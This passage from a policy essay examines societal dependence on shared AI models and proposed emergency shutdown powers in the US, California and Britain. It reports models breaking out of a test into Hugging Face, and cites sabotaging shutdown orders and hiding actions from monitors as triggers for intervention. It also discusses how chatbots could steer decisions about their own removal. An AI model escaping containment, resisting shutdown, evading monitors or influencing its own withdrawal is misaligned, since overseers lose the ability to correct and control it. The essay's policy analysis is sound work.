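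The same AI supplier can serve hospitals, banks and phone companies. Sienicki and Sienicki note that institutions relying on shared models may fail together. Electricity has the same property, so this risk is not wholly new. Shared dependence makes fallbacks less reliable than they look from inside one industry. For example, a bank may plan to answer customers by telephone if its AI fails, but that plan doesn't work if the phone company uses the same model to run its network.

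Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and neither the developer nor its government can switch off those copies. This makes a dangerous model harder to remove. It also makes a supplier easier to replace, since a hospital that runs its own copy won't lose it through a bankruptcy or a foreign order. A government worried about both dangerous models and dependence on foreign suppliers will have to accept some of one risk to reduce the other.

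An AI system might also influence the decision whether to remove it. Companies have long lobbied for their products, and German firms that had committed to Russian gas advised the government on whether the country could do without it. Unlike a COBOL program, however, a chatbot talks to its users. Hila points out that companies can design chatbots to encourage emotional attachment and dependence, which would give users a reason to oppose a withdrawal even if the system had no aims of its own. Officials may also ask an AI system to estimate what it would cost to remove AI, and they would have difficulty checking the answer if they had not kept up their own expertise. In the withdrawals of 2023 to 2026, the resistance came from people, companies and courts rather than from the AI systems.

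### What governments think they can switch off

Governments began to argue openly about emergency shutdowns of AI in 2026. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The secretary of homeland security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

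The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company runs the system for outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government could intervene if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down or hid its actions from monitors, or if its unintended behaviour caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Officials would have to match the order to the danger, so they might first order the company to disable a single capability. The company would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers.

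Under the bill, a company could also have to move the services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. This part of the bill bears most directly on lock-in, because it would make someone responsible for a fallback before an emergency. An earlier version would be a good fallback if the fault was new in the latest model, but a poor one if all the company's models shared it.

A company that ignored an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). That is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its model. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine with about a seventh of its revenue and keep the model running. The fine would deter a small developer much more than a large one, whose model is likely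 to have more people depending on it.

Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, told Reason that companies might treat the legal requirements as a ceiling and stop competing on safety. He also thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to solve problems like the Hugging Face breach. His doubt about speed is reasonable for a cyberattack that lasts minutes but applies less to a model that does harm over weeks. The US government had already got Fable 5 removed within hours without this law.

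California has moved closer to a shutdown power for AI. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). On 18 September 2026, he signed an executive order that did not impose a shutdown requirement but gave officials until 16 November to report on whether one was feasible (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026).

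The resulting report recommended that the state be able to halt a model immediately, given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect before court review, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once it had passed. Developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

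None of this is binding without new legislation, which California's legislators could propose from 7 December. CalMatters still described a lack of federal AI rules when Newsom released the report on 18 November. Newsom is a likely presidential candidate and has contrasted the plan with President Trump's approach, so the legislature's response will be better evidence than the plan itself of what California is prepared to do.

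In Britain, campaigners tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would have let ministers close data centres in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that it would also have made data-centre operators install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The exercises might have been the most useful part, because they could have shown which services stop when a data centre shuts down. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar last-resort power in the House of Lords.

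The government rejected the idea of a kill switch on 11 September. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026)). This reason does not show that the country is past the rollback threshold, because Britain could lack the power to stop a foreign model even if nobody in Britain depended on it. Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports the related argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

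Ministers have since sought other powers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a government amendment of 19 October meant to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords quoted in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, says other amendments could force companies to get security clearance for technology contracts before signing them. Checking contracts before they are signed is the easy, early kind of control that Collingridge favoured, but it can't help with a system that people already use.

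An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argued in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting them all down to stop one would do more damage than the original fault. He recommends knowing which systems each AI agent can reach, so that staff can cut off that agent alone. This is good advice for a single faulty agent, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of a fault in every model. If he is right about the damage, these organisations are past the rollback threshold, but he gives no figures to support the claim.

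The American and British positions conflict less than they appear to. The American proposals concern specific companies' models, and a government has already shown that it can remove such models. The British statement is about AI in general, which the American proposals contain no plan for withdrawing either. Officials deciding whether to shut down a widely used model would also need to know what its users would lose and how long they could manage without it. The American bill would require companies to notify users where possible, but a notice sent after the shutdown order would come too late for users to build a fallback.
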